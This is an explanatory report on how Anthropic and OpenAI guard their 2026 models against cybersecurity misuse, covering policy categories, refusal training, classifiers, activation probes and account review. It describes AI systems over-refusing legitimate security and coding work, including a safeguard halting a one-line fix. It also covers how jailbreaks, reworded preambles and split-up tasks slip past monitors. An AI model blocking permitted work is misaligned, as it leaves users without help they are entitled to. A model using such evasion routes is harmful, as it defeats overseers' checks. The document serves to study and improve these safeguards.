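# Guardrails that block cybersecurity as a topic in AI models: how they work and why they are hard to make both effective and unobtrusive

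## What a topic-level guardrail is and why cybersecurity is a hard topic to block

A guardrail keeps an AI language model from giving certain answers or taking certain actions. A topic-level guardrail acts on a request because of its subject, more than because of the specific harm an answer would do. During 2026, the American AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI put guardrails around cybersecurity (the protection of computers, networks and data from intruders) on their most capable models. These guardrails block some requests, send others to a weaker model, and reserve some abilities for users whose identity and purpose the company has checked.

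The request "find vulnerabilities in my code" shows why cybersecurity is a hard topic to block. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a program do what its owner never meant it to do. A developer might send this request before releasing a product, then fix whatever the model finds. An intruder who has stolen the same code, or downloaded it because the owner publishes it, could send the same request and use the results to look for a way in. The word "my" doesn't prove that the user owns the code. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) gives a nearly identical example, a request to scan a private codebase for a standard list of web security flaws, which could be a legitimate test or the start of a break-in.

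Requests don't have to sound worse as the stakes rise, either. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that this Anthropic model found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The researchers prompted it with a paragraph that essentially amounted to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program." They sent the most severe findings to the software's maintainers for repair, but a thief could have used the same paragraph. Help that serves both protection and attack is called dual use, and Anthropic's guide to the cyber safeguards on a later model applies the term to all security capabilities.

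The word "guardrail" covers several mechanisms. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) mentions lists of banned phrases, classifiers, a second model that judges an answer and, for models that run code, a monitor that can stop the run. Two mechanisms matter most for cybersecurity, and either can leave a user without an answer. Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline certain requests. A safety classifier is a separate automated system that reads requests or answers and flags those it judges risky. Some papers, such as *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (2024), use "guardrail" only for external systems. In practice, developers combine refusal training with external systems. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which covers a programming model, lists safety training and a conversation monitor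 as layers of one system.

### Blocking by topic, by task or by intent

A topic-level guardrail blocks requests based only on their subject. A strict one treats a student's question about encryption the same way as a plan to disable a hospital's network. Guardrails can also block by task, based on what the answer would accomplish, or by intent, based on who is asking and why.

Linder and colleagues show the difference between topic and task by extending their codebase request one step at a time. A scan for syntax errors adds nothing to an attack. A scan for security flaws adds a little, but an attacker would still have to work out how to use them. If the user also asks for an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw, the model does the main technical work. If the user then asks it to find exposed targets on the internet and run the exploit against them, the model carries out most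 of the attack. A rule based only on topic treats the last three requests the same, while a rule based on tasks can allow the security scan and block the exploit. An attacker may still split a project into steps that each look harmless, a tactic known as decomposition. Linder and colleagues concede that their scheme, which rates one request at a time, can miss this.

Developers would most like to know a user's intent, but the text of a request is a poor guide to it. The same researchers compared two requests that differed only in their preamble. Both asked the model to search a company's cloud storage for files that appear to hold passwords, collect them, and then clear the activity logs. Three leading models refused one version and complied with the other. A guardrail that relies on stated purpose therefore favours whoever states a better purpose, and the researchers conclude that a request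 alone does not, in general, reveal its author's intent. The facts that would settle it are mostly outside the conversation. For a penetration test, in which a company hires people to break into its own systems, Anthropic says these facts are who is doing the work and under what authorisation.

Actual guardrails mix these approaches. When Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it described the cyber safeguard in terms of topic, saying that a less capable model would answer any request the classifiers detected as related to cybersecurity. In a later guide, the company sorted activities by risk and said it did not intend to block all cybersecurity work, but it acknowledged blocking a large fraction of low-risk dual-use requests. For many users, this task-based policy therefore works much like a block on the topic.

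### Why security does not separate from programming

A product can block some topics with almost no loss of usefulness. A bank's chatbot can decline medical questions, for example, because the bank does not offer medical advice and such questions seldom come up when a customer asks about an overdraft. The survey *Large Language Model Safety* (2024) describes rules of this sort as "topical guardrails", a category in a toolkit from the chip maker NVIDIA, and distinguishes them from guardrails against harmful content.

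AI models struggle to stay on topic even when the boundary is clear. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, instructed 20 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) to act as 21 different single-purpose assistants, then asked them off-topic questions. On average, the models accepted 12.24% of the plain off-topic questions and 70.72% of those reworded to look on-topic. One large model, Qwen-3 (235B), accepted 99.05% of the legitimate questions in English and refused 99.32% of the plain off-topic ones, but refused only 28.70% of the disguised ones. These models date from 2024 and 2025 and relied on written instructions alone, without a separate classifier, so the rates are weak evidence of how a guardrail built in 2026 would perform. The kind of mistake is still relevant, because anyone who looks closely at a medical question disguised as a banking question will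 agree that a bank's assistant should have declined it.

People often can't agree on whether a request is about programming or security, because it is about both. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* gives the example of a healthcare policy chatbot that writes Python code on request. Writing code is plainly off-topic for that chatbot, but it is the whole job of a coding assistant, and much of that job is security work even when nobody calls it that.

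Most programs that people use over a network have a login, and a developer who asks why users stay signed in after changing their passwords is fixing a bug and closing a security hole at once. A form that accepts a customer's name has to reject text that the database would treat as a command, both to keep the program from failing and to keep attackers out. Someone also has to decide which employee or program may open which file. Carlini and colleagues had the model rank each project's files by how likely they were to contain interesting flaws. A file at the bottom might only define some constants, while one at the top might read raw data from the internet or handle logins, which are among the most ordinary things software does.

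The most instructive case involves memory handling. Operating systems and browsers rely heavily on C and C++, languages in which the programmer manages memory directly and a small mistake can make a program write where it should not. FFmpeg, a library that many video services use, splits each frame of video into "slices" and keeps a table of which slice owns each part of the picture. The table used the number 65,535 to mean "no owner yet", but nothing stopped the slice counter from reaching 65,535. In a file with enough slices, the number took on both meanings, and the program wrote outside its memory. The mistake dated from 2003, and a rewrite in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability, though the researchers do not consider it critical. A programmer who asked a model for help with that mismatch would have been asking about a counting error and doing vulnerability research at the same time.

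Patching, the repair of flaws in released software, can also help both defenders and attackers. Repairing a flaw requires understanding it, and the finished patch shows attackers where the flaw was; Anthropic notes that they can sometimes build an exploit from it. The same is true of system administration. Linder and colleagues discuss a request for ways to make a script run whenever a user logs into a Windows computer. Standard catalogues of attack methods list this as a technique for keeping access to a machine after a break-in. The researchers' experts rated the request low in risk and "quite common" among legitimate users, since companies set up their employees' computers this way. The catalogues put a similar request about a Cisco network device in the same category, but the experts rated it riskier because legitimate users seldom need it and an intruder there is harder to detect.

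Defenders also have to use the same language as attackers. The question "how does this persistence mechanism work?", which asks how malicious software survives a restart, closely resembles a request for such a mechanism. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) measured how well the text of a prompt predicts whether a model will refuse it. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, keywords scored only 0.572, while a numerical summary of the prompt's overall meaning scored 0.827. This suggests that the models avoid a broad range of related meanings, which would explain why a defender gains little by choosing milder words, but it does not establish why the models refuse.

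According to Carlini and colleagues, Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to break into software. They attribute the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and say the same improvements that help the model patch flaws also help it exploit them. A developer presumably cannot leave out the attacking skill without weakening the programming skill, so the control has to act on requests and answers, which can disrupt harmless work. Anthropic acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that a new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and OpenAI warns in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its checks may interrupt "work that does not appear directly related to cybersecurity".

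### Two kinds of error

A guardrail can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless request it blocks, and a false negative is a harmful request it lets through. The table shows invented counts for a classifier given 1,000 requests, 50 of them harmful.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 40 | 10 (false negatives) | 50 |
| Harmless requests | 60 (false positives) | 890 | 950 |
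| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful requests that the classifier flags, which here is 40 out of 50, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged requests that are harmful, which here is 40 out of 100, or 40%.

Both measures depend on what the classifier is meant to detect. Suppose all 100 flagged requests concern cybersecurity. The classifier then has a precision of 100% as a detector of the topic, but still 40% as a filter for harm. A better topic detector would not help the 60 harmless users who lost their answers, because the classifier had already identified the subject of their requests correctly. This is what dual use means in practice for a guardrail, and it is why a developer can report excellent accuracy on the topic while programmers complain of constant interruptions.

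A guardrail can avoid false negatives by blocking everything, or false positives by passing everything, but Amer and colleagues prove that for some rules no guardrail can avoid both. A guardrail can enforce a ban on a fixed list of phrases without error. It can't do this for a rule about what code will do when it runs, for the same reason that no general procedure can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. If a model can produce every possible text, a guardrail that blocks everything such a rule forbids must also block infinitely many outputs that the rule permits. The proof doesn't measure how often guardrails make mistakes in ordinary use, where they may still be very accurate. But the cybersecurity harms that developers fear mostly depend on what code does, so developers have to choose which errors to accept.

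### Why developers introduced these guardrails in 2026

The guardrails followed a rapid rise in the models' capabilities. OpenAI grades its models under its Preparedness Framework, a published policy that ties safeguards to levels of dangerous capability. On February 5, 2026, it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as "High" in cybersecurity. OpenAI defines a High model as one that removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. The company had no definitive evidence that the model could do this and applied the label as a precaution.

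Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7 but withheld it from general release. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected companies and maintainers of critical software access to the model for defensive work. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) states that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. On June 9 the company released Claude Fable 5, a model of comparable ability ("Mythos-class"), to the public with guardrails. A restricted group received the same underlying model without the cyber guardrails, as Claude Mythos 5.

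OpenAI used its "Critical" cybersecurity label for the first time on September 1, for GPT-6 Astra. It released the model two days later, along with *Safety overview* (2026). A model is Critical if, without human help, it can find and build working exploits for previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

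## Where developers draw the line between permitted and blocked security work

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published outlines of which security work their models with cyber guardrails will still do for the public. Both companies sort requests by task, from routine repair to sabotage, rather than banning the whole subject. They classify several common tasks differently, and both have changed their rules since publishing them.

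### Anthropic's four categories for Fable 5

Anthropic trains Fable 5's classifiers to distinguish four categories of cybersecurity use. It wants them to block everything in the most dangerous category, "prohibited use". This includes ransomware, programs that wipe disks, attacks that knock a service offline, digital sabotage of power or water systems, and developing, improving or debugging malware. It also includes hiding from security software and copying stolen data off its owner's devices. Anthropic admits that defenders regularly use some of these techniques, but prohibits them because they have a high potential for harm and are common in real attacks.

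Anthropic's "high-risk dual use" category includes penetration testing, bug bounties (hunting for flaws that a company pays outsiders to report), writing exploits, and moving from one compromised machine to the next. It also includes security assessments of industrial controls, core telephone networks and payment systems, because the target can matter as much as the technique. Anthropic accepts that security professionals do this work every day, but it expects to block it on Fable 5, even for hired penetration testers, "until we have better controls to limit access to known good actors".

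The "low-risk dual use" category leans towards defence. It includes scanning systems exposed to the internet, researching the dark web, testing encryption protocols, and finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools could already find. Anthropic does not consider this category highly concerning and expects to allow many of its prompts. It still blocks "a large fraction" of them as a safety margin, refusing requests that are probably harmless in order to miss fewer dangerous ones. Users therefore can't tell from the list whether a particular scan will be allowed.

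The last category, "benign use", matters most to programmers. It includes secure coding, debugging, installing patches, configuring firewalls, reading logs, responding to incidents, general network administration and malware reverse engineering (taking a malicious program apart to see what it does). Anthropic does not intend the classifiers to block any of this work, and says that any blocks are likely to be false positives caused by the safety margin. For repairs, the category covers only "fixing simple or already identified vulnerabilities in code". Asking the model to look for unknown flaws and then fix them counts as dual use.

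Anthropic's cyber classifiers do not cover some activities that many people would call hacking, such as cheating at games, scraping websites, solving captchas, and running scams that involve no malware. Separate classifiers deal with some of these, and the company does not consider others harmful.

### OpenAI's three levels

OpenAI derived its scheme from a study of what large, sustained cyber campaigns require, which it distinguishes from opportunistic crime such as phishing and basic malware. The February system card for GPT-5.3-Codex describes three main levels:

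- *Low-risk dual use* means a request with a legitimate or educational purpose that could plausibly support an attack if someone misused the answer.
- *High-risk dual use* means complex exploitation, large-scale scanning, vulnerability research by an agent (a model that works through many steps with tools), or the use of offensive tools against well-defended systems. The request must stop short of deploying malware, removing data or causing damage.
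- *Harmful actions* are unauthorised or destructive acts against other people's systems, such as running malware, stealing passwords or chaining several exploits together.

These definitions are short, and OpenAI does not publish example lists as long as Anthropic's. OpenAI shows the boundary more clearly in its list of uses supported through trusted access, its programme for giving high-risk dual-use help to users whose identity it has checked. The table's right-hand column is based partly on that list.

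| Task | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Secure coding and debugging | Benign | No level named |
| Malware reverse engineering | Benign | High-risk dual use |
| Cryptographic research | Low-risk dual use (testing protocols) | High-risk dual use |
| Scanning | Low-risk dual use (public systems) | High-risk dual use (at large scale) |
| Penetration testing | High-risk dual use | High-risk dual use |
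| Evading detection | Prohibited | High-risk dual use (for testing defences) |
| Writing malware | Prohibited | Harmful action |

Anthropic and OpenAI agree on how to treat malware writing and penetration testing, and neither singles out ordinary programming as a risk. They disagree most about defensive work that involves dangerous material. Anthropic considers taking a virus apart to write a detection rule suitable for everyone, while OpenAI classes it as a sensitive use. OpenAI is more permissive about evading detection, which it supports for verified users who are testing defences, while Anthropic's guide to Fable 5 lists it alongside ransomware. Both companies employ specialists and have studied real attacks, so their differences suggest that the facts about a task do not determine how it should be classified.

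The two companies also handled the middle level, high-risk dual use, differently at first. Anthropic set out to block it on Fable 5. OpenAI allowed it by default for any logged-in user of GPT-5.3-Codex, subject to monitoring, and required frequent users to verify their identity. But the system card that describes this access rule also says that OpenAI trained the model to withhold high-risk details while being as helpful as it could, and that a monitor blocks such content. It is therefore not entirely clear what unverified users actually received.

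### Both lines have moved

OpenAI revised its definitions before publishing them, and its testers had used an earlier version of the policy. The company warned that it might change the policy again. Later changes have mostly narrowed what unverified users can do.

When OpenAI introduced trusted access for GPT-5.5, it illustrated the boundary with a publicly known flaw in React, a widely used library for building web pages. In the example, a user wanted a proof of concept, a small exploit that demonstrates the flaw, to check that a repair worked. OpenAI presented this as a defensive task, yet the default version of GPT-5.5 either flagged the chat as a possible cybersecurity risk or declined to write the exploit and offered safer help. OpenAI recommended that defenders use trusted access for malware analysis, patch validation and even secure code review. Penetration testing could require a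 further level of access and a specialised model.

By August, OpenAI had named its access tiers "Daybreak Blue" and "Daybreak Red". It acknowledged in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) that its system-level safeguards "can also block legitimate defensive work". Even with those safeguards removed, GPT-5.6 Sol still declined requests such as penetration testing of live systems, because the model had its own refusal training.

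The line moved again in September with GPT-6 Astra. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the public version reviews and patches code but refuses to create proof-of-concept exploits. In OpenAI's own tests, reported in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model without special access completed only 2.4% of tasks requiring such an exploit and 7.4% of tasks requiring red teaming, a rehearsal of a real attack. For users outside the access programme, a monitor also blocks chained exploits and large-scale vulnerability research by agents. In February, logged-in users had access to high-risk capabilities by default, but OpenAI's default is now close to the one Anthropic chose for Fable 5.

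Astra also has a second, stricter boundary, which OpenAI switches on for accounts it judges to be higher risk. OpenAI trained the model to refuse most dual-use work when this boundary is on. For these accounts, the guardrail comes close to a ban on all security work that an attacker might want. The same question about scanning a network can therefore get an answer on one account and a refusal on another.

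Anthropic has redrawn its line mainly by offering verified users more. In October 2026 it divided access to its newer Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models into three tiers, and it also sorts tasks by tier. The public versions can still be used for reviewing code, patching known issues, triaging alerts and "finding vulnerabilities in your own source code". But Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* warns that the classifiers may interrupt malware analysis, and the company now lists malware analysis and incident response under its first verified tier. The guide to Fable 5 classed both as benign. Anthropic may have changed its policy, or it may only be describing false positives more frankly, since the October page describes what users of different models can expect and does not assign tasks to the four categories.

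Verified users seem to face fewer outright prohibitions. Anthropic names six things it forbids in every tier: mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference, and any request that states a malicious intent. The list, which is not exhaustive, does not mention evading detection or building malware. The second tier, for organisations whose core work is offensive testing, covers "offensive tool development". At least some work that Anthropic describes as prohibited on Fable 5 therefore now seems to be open to a sufficiently trusted red team.

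### Rating a request on five scales

The companies' categories specify how to treat the tasks they list but offer little guidance on other tasks. Linder and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI security company Irregular, tried to supply that guidance. They asked specialists to write harmless, ambiguous and malicious prompts and rate each one on a set of scales. The researchers then looked for prompts with identical ratings that a reasonable policy might still treat differently. Each time they found such a case, they added or redefined a scale, and they stopped when they could find no more obvious ones.

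They settled on five dimensions. *Offensive action contribution* is how much of an attack the answer would carry out. *Offensive risk* is the harm that could follow if the user were malicious, given how far it would spread, whether anyone could reverse it, and how soon a defender would notice. *Technical complexity* is the expertise the answer contains. *Defensive benefit* is how much the answer could improve someone's security. *Expected frequency for legitimate users* is how often honest people make such a request.

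The researchers combine the dimensions to estimate how much an answer helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Contribution and complexity together indicate how much the answer raises an attacker's chance of success, and risk indicates how much damage a successful attack would do. For defenders, benefit counts for more when many people make the request. Complexity increases both estimates, because an expert answer helps a novice defender as much as it helps a novice attacker. The researchers count harm per answer but defensive value across all users, because they reason that a small fraction of attacks causes a disproportionate share of the damage.

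Their versions of a request to scan a private codebase illustrate the first dimension. The syntax check is rated as no contribution or almost none, and the security scan as "minimal." Also asking for an exploit raises the rating to "meaningful," and asking the model to find targets and attack them raises it to "full or near-full automation." Anthropic's scheme would rank the requests similarly, with the syntax check as benign, a basic scan as low-risk dual use, and the exploit as high-risk dual use. OpenAI would count the final request as a harmful action because it breaks into other people's systems.

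One scale is not enough when two requests contribute equally to an attack. The paper's main example is the pair of prompts about scripts that run automatically, one for Windows and one for a Cisco network device. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, gives both the same label. So do two models that divide an attack into stages, the Cyber Kill Chain from the defence company Lockheed Martin and a life cycle published by the security firm Mandiant. A refusal policy based on any of the three would presumably treat the prompts alike, but the experts' ratings differ on three of five dimensions.

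| Dimension | Windows prompt | Cisco prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | Meaningful | Meaningful |
| Offensive risk | Low | Medium |
| Technical complexity | Apprentice (about 1–3 years' experience) | Expert (10 years or more) |
| Defensive benefit | Negligible | Negligible |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | Quite common | Quite uncommon |

Turning these ratings into decisions requires a policy, and Linder and colleagues sketch three without recommending any. The strictest allows a request only if its offensive risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate. It would refuse a request to strengthen a company's domain-name settings because the experts rated the risk as medium, even though they thought it would contribute nothing to an attack. The two looser policies allow that request. Only the loosest allows a request to turn off a monitoring system's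 alerts about traffic to a particular address, which could be routine maintenance or preparation for a theft.

The strictest policy would also refuse the Windows prompt, despite its low risk, because the experts saw negligible defensive benefit in it. But making a script run at login is ordinary administration, which is useful for reasons unrelated to defence. The paper's own example of a task with negligible defensive benefit is converting a folder of images from one format to another. The strictest policy would refuse that too if it were applied to every request, so it could only work behind another filter that first picked out the requests about security. The researchers concede that this policy is certain to be too restrictive. The looser policies have a milder form of the same problem, because only the frequency scale reflects everyday usefulness at all.

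### Content against stated intent

The experts ignored a prompt's stated purpose and rated only what it asked the model to do. The strongest evidence for this approach comes from two cloud-storage requests that differed only in their preamble. The three models refused the one that announced a malicious purpose and complied with the other. According to Linder and colleagues, the experts rated the requested actions as a meaningful part of an attack, with moderate risk, limited defensive benefit and little legitimate demand. Judging by content would have made the models stricter here, because the request they accepted asked for the same actions as the one they refused.

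The researchers also report that three leading models refused to help get past a website's defences against automated scraping but complied with the bare cloud-storage request. Anthropic's cyber classifiers don't cover scraping, though it may break a site's rules. The models apparently responded more to how the request sounded than to the damage it could do.

A policy that ignored intent completely would be hard to defend, however. If someone asks for a Windows login script and says it is for spying on a former partner, that is a reason to refuse, even though such scripts are common and low in risk. Anthropic forbids requests with a stated malicious intent in every tier, including the one for its most trusted users. This rule will mostly catch careless people, since attackers can leave out their purpose. A claim of good purpose is not much of a reason to comply, because anyone can make it.

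Penetration testing is a harder case, because a lawful test and a crime can have identical content. Anthropic says that context separates them, and OpenAI's definition of a harmful action depends on whether the user has authorisation and whose system it is. Rating the content more carefully cannot establish either fact. Linder and colleagues recognise this and suggest giving verified users a more permissive policy. Their fifth dimension still involves some guessing about intent, because they treat an unusual request as a weak sign of malice, though they caution that many legitimate tasks, such as periodic security updates, are also infrequent. Content is a better basis for a decision than a preamble, but decisions about high-risk dual use also require information from outside the conversation.

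### What the ratings depend on

Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome*, a summary of the research, describes the framework as a synthesis of expert judgement, not an objective measurement. The experts mostly agreed about how much of an attack an answer would perform, but they disagreed about whether extracting data from a file that holds a Windows network's accounts takes an apprentice or a more experienced practitioner. Linder and colleagues call the frequency ratings "highly subjective", because each expert drew on the workplaces they knew, and recommend using collected data instead. OpenAI reports a similar problem with its own scheme, in which training and calibration reduce disagreements over borderline labels but do not remove them.

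The paper compares two prompts to show that complexity alone could justify different decisions. In one, the user asks the model to copy every customer record to an outside server and skip the company's normal approval process. In the other, a development team asks for a tool to test its own gateway against well-known attacks. Experts gave both prompts the same ratings, including a high defensive benefit, except for complexity, because they thought the testing tool required more expertise. The paper's hypothetical policy allows the copying and refuses the tool, though many security teams would want the opposite. The framework helps auditors see such judgements in a policy, but it doesn't ensure that they are sound.

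The experts also assigned the ratings by hand, and there is no automatic way to do it yet. A company that answers millions of requests would have to train a classifier on their labels, and the classifier would add its own mistakes. Because the framework also rates each prompt in isolation, it can miss a harmful task split across several prompts. Linder and colleagues therefore consider it necessary but not sufficient.

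### When a rule about tasks becomes a block on the topic

Written policies draw distinctions that a classifier cannot always detect. Anthropic's guide lists persistence as high-risk dual use and general IT administration as benign, and the Windows prompt fits both entries. Anthropic permits vulnerability finding when other widely available models could find the same flaw and wants to block it when they could not. But a request to check a program for flaws reads the same in both cases, and nobody knows how obscure a flaw is until someone has found it. Permission to look for vulnerabilities in "your own" source code depends on ownership, which the text of a request does not prove.

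If a classifier can't distinguish between two tasks, it has to treat them alike, and a developer worried about attacks will usually prefer to block both. Anthropic says that, with the safety margin it chose for Fable 5, a request has to look "very clearly safe" to avoid triggering the classifier. Few requests that mention logins, memory errors or network access look that safe to a classifier. The policy still lists specific tasks, but people whose work resembles the blocked ones are in effect blocked from the whole topic.

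## How a request is checked and what happens when it is flagged

In November 2026, an engineer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to look for easy security improvements in his own product. According to techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), the agent found a simple oversight that needed a one-line fix, but a safeguard stopped the work after he told the agent to go ahead.

A cybersecurity request can go through three kinds of checks. The model may decline it because of its training. Separate classifiers scan the request and the answer, often while the model is still generating the answer. Afterwards, the company may review the account's activity across many conversations.

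### What the model learns to decline

OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to answer low-risk dual-use requests in full, give only partial help with high-risk ones, and refuse harmful actions. OpenAI calls the partial help a "safe-complete". Someone who asks for an exploit, for example, might get an explanation of the flaw and advice on patching it, but no working exploit.

In OpenAI's tests, which favoured difficult and ambiguous prompts, the model followed the policy more often than GPT-5.2-Codex. It did so slightly less often than GPT-5.2-Thinking, a general-purpose model, but was more helpful with legitimate security work. Even within this one layer, some of the gain in helpfulness may have reduced compliance.

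A weakness of refusal training is that the same model screens the request and talks with the user. A user can reword the request, argue or invent a context until the model complies. A prompt that gets past the safeguards is called a jailbreak. A separate classifier does not converse with the user, so a story that works on the model may not work on the classifier.

A second layer helps most when it misses different requests from the first. If the model and a classifier each miss 10% of harmful requests, only 1% get past both when their misses are unrelated, but 10% do when both miss the same requests. OpenAI gives this as its reason for training GPT-6 Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers.

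### OpenAI's two-stage monitor

For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI adapted a design that it had first used against biological misuse. The monitor covers the user's prompts, the model's answers and its tool calls (the commands an agent sends to other programs). It works as follows:

1. A topical classifier, which is small and fast, decides whether the content concerns cybersecurity. It does not judge whether the content is dangerous.
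2. If the answer is no, the check ends there. If it is yes, the system passes the content to a reasoning monitor.
3. The reasoning monitor, a slower language model, compares the content with OpenAI's written policy and decides which category it belongs to, if any.
4. The system lets low-risk content through and blocks high-risk dual use and harmful actions. It can also send risky traffic to a weaker model and record the flag against the account.

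OpenAI likens the reasoning monitor to gpt-oss-safeguard, its open-weight model for classifying content according to a policy that a developer supplies in ordinary language. Such a model can apply a revised policy without retraining, which is useful because OpenAI has often changed its definitions. It can also take context into account. Requests to repair a login page and to break into one are both about cybersecurity, and only the reasoning monitor is meant to distinguish between them.

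The topical classifier saves money and time by reducing the number of messages the reasoning monitor has to check. Suppose, for illustration, that the classifier costs 1 unit per message, the reasoning monitor costs 100, and the classifier flags 50,000 of a million messages as cybersecurity. Running the reasoning monitor on every message would cost 100 million units. Running the classifier on every message and the monitor only on the flagged ones would cost 6 million. The saving is large whenever cybersecurity is a small part of the traffic. Most users also avoid the delay of a second check.

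The arrangement makes one kind of mistake cheap. If the topical classifier wrongly flags a cooking recipe, the reasoning monitor can clear it, and the user may never notice. The opposite mistake is final, because the reasoning monitor never receives what the topical classifier lets through. The recall of the whole system is therefore a product:

overall recall = share of harmful content the topical classifier passes on × share of that content the reasoning monitor flags

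If the topical classifier flags 90% of harmful content and the reasoning monitor catches 80% of what is flagged, the system catches 72%, and improving the monitor could never raise the total above 90%. OpenAI set its topical classifier to catch at least 90% of cybersecurity content. That target covers the whole subject, so the share of harmful content it catches could be higher or lower. Blatant attacks should be easier to recognise than routine security work, but attackers have a reason to disguise their requests.

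### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's approach goes back to a 2025 paper by Sharma, Tong and colleagues, *Constitutional Classifiers*. The "constitution" is a list, in ordinary language, of the kinds of content the classifiers should allow and the kinds they should block. The researchers had a language model write many example requests and answers for each kind, varied them by translating and rephrasing, and trained classifiers on the results. The list of allowed content matters as much as the list of blocked content, because a classifier needs examples of both to find the boundary. In Anthropic's illustration, a classifier should allow a recipe for mustard but block one for mustard gas.

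The 2025 system had two classifiers. One checked the user's input before the model answered. The other checked the output as it appeared, estimating after each token (a word or piece of a word) whether the full answer would be harmful, so it could stop the model partway through. The classifiers raised the share of ordinary traffic that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

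Cunningham, Wei and colleagues described a successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). The older output classifier checked answers on their own, but an answer can look innocent without the question. The new version checks the answer together with the conversation. This takes more computing, so the researchers added a lightweight screen that examines all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to the classifier. They report that the full system used one-fortieth of the computing needed to run the new classifier on everything, and that it refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

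Both companies use a check that takes little compute, followed by one that takes more. OpenAI's first check flags a subject, while the one in the 2026 paper flags signs of harm. The low refusal rates in the two papers are a poor guide to how often cybersecurity requests would be refused, because the research mainly concerned chemical, biological and similar weapons. Few people ask about those in a day's work, whereas a large share of Claude's users write software.

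Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that classifiers run on every request. They also check everything else the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memories of earlier conversations. A developer can therefore trigger a block without mentioning security, for instance by asking for a summary of a server log that records an attack.

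### Reading the model's internal state

The classifiers in OpenAI's February system worked on text. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added activation classifiers, which work on activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes each token. The simplest activation classifier is a linear probe. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and raises a flag if the total exceeds a threshold. The model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds very little computation.

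Activations can also contain information that the text lacks. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* describes linear probes for five open-weight models. The probes were trained on pairs of Python functions, one with a security flaw and the other with that flaw fixed. The researchers then tested them on real, publicly disclosed flaws of types not seen in training. The probes picked up signs of insecure code that the models did not mention when asked. The study covers flawed code, not harmful requests, so it supports this general idea more than any particular guardrail.

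OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra uses activation classifiers, which look for patterns suggesting that the model may be about to produce harmful content. If they find one while the model is writing, the system stops sending text to the user and a separate check examines the content. If that check confirms the harm, the answer ends. Otherwise the text resumes, so a false alarm causes only a brief delay. OpenAI uses this method for higher-risk cases, and has to retrain and retune the classifiers for each model because activation patterns differ.

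Astra also retains the two-stage monitor for all conversations, but the first stage now runs several topical classifiers in parallel, some on text and others on activations. A flag from any of them sends the content to the reasoning monitor. This addresses the earlier design's main weakness, because content now fails to reach the reasoning monitor only if every classifier misses it. Two classifiers that each caught 90% would together catch 99% if their misses were unrelated, though in practice both will probably miss some of the same content. The change also sends more false alarms to the reasoning monitor.

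### From one conversation to the whole account

Splitting a task into smaller steps can defeat checks on single messages. In planning for Astra, OpenAI assumes that a user may spread the steps "across sessions, accounts, products, and tools". It therefore gives its monitors more context, including activity from other conversations, for accounts it considers higher risk. It also switches on Astra's stricter refusal boundary for these accounts.

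Account review is slower than the other checks and involves more human judgement. When the reasoning monitor flagged a session in GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI ran further automated analysis and sent some high-risk cases to human reviewers. It recorded strikes against each account and considered the potential harm and the user's apparent intent. Depending on the result, it could warn the user, restrict access to advanced cyber abilities, or suspend or ban the account. With Astra, OpenAI can also increase monitoring, tighten what it blocks, or invite the user to apply for trusted access.

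A record of a user's activity is better evidence of intent than one request, but much of that record comes from the same imperfect monitors. A penetration tester does high-risk work every day and will collect more flags than a criminal who asks once. OpenAI calls account enforcement a "coarse" tool for this reason. False positives also weaken enforcement because reviewers who have to read many harmless sessions take longer to reach the dangerous ones.

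An account's record could also count in a user's favour. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* lists "a range of account trust signals" among the ways the company is trying to block fewer legitimate requests, but does not specify the signals.

### What a wrongly flagged user loses

The mildest outcome is a refusal or partial answer from the model itself. The user can see roughly what is missing, explain their purpose and try again. A partial answer may be enough for a developer to patch a flaw, but it doesn't help someone who needs a working exploit to test the patch.

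Fallback means sending a flagged request to a less capable model. Fable 5 hands offensive cybersecurity requests to Claude Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model, and GPT-5.3-Codex handed risky traffic to GPT-5.2. This is meant to withhold only the newest model's extra ability. An honest user still gets an answer, and for a routine question it may be just as good. The user loses more on difficult work, which is presumably why they chose the stronger model.

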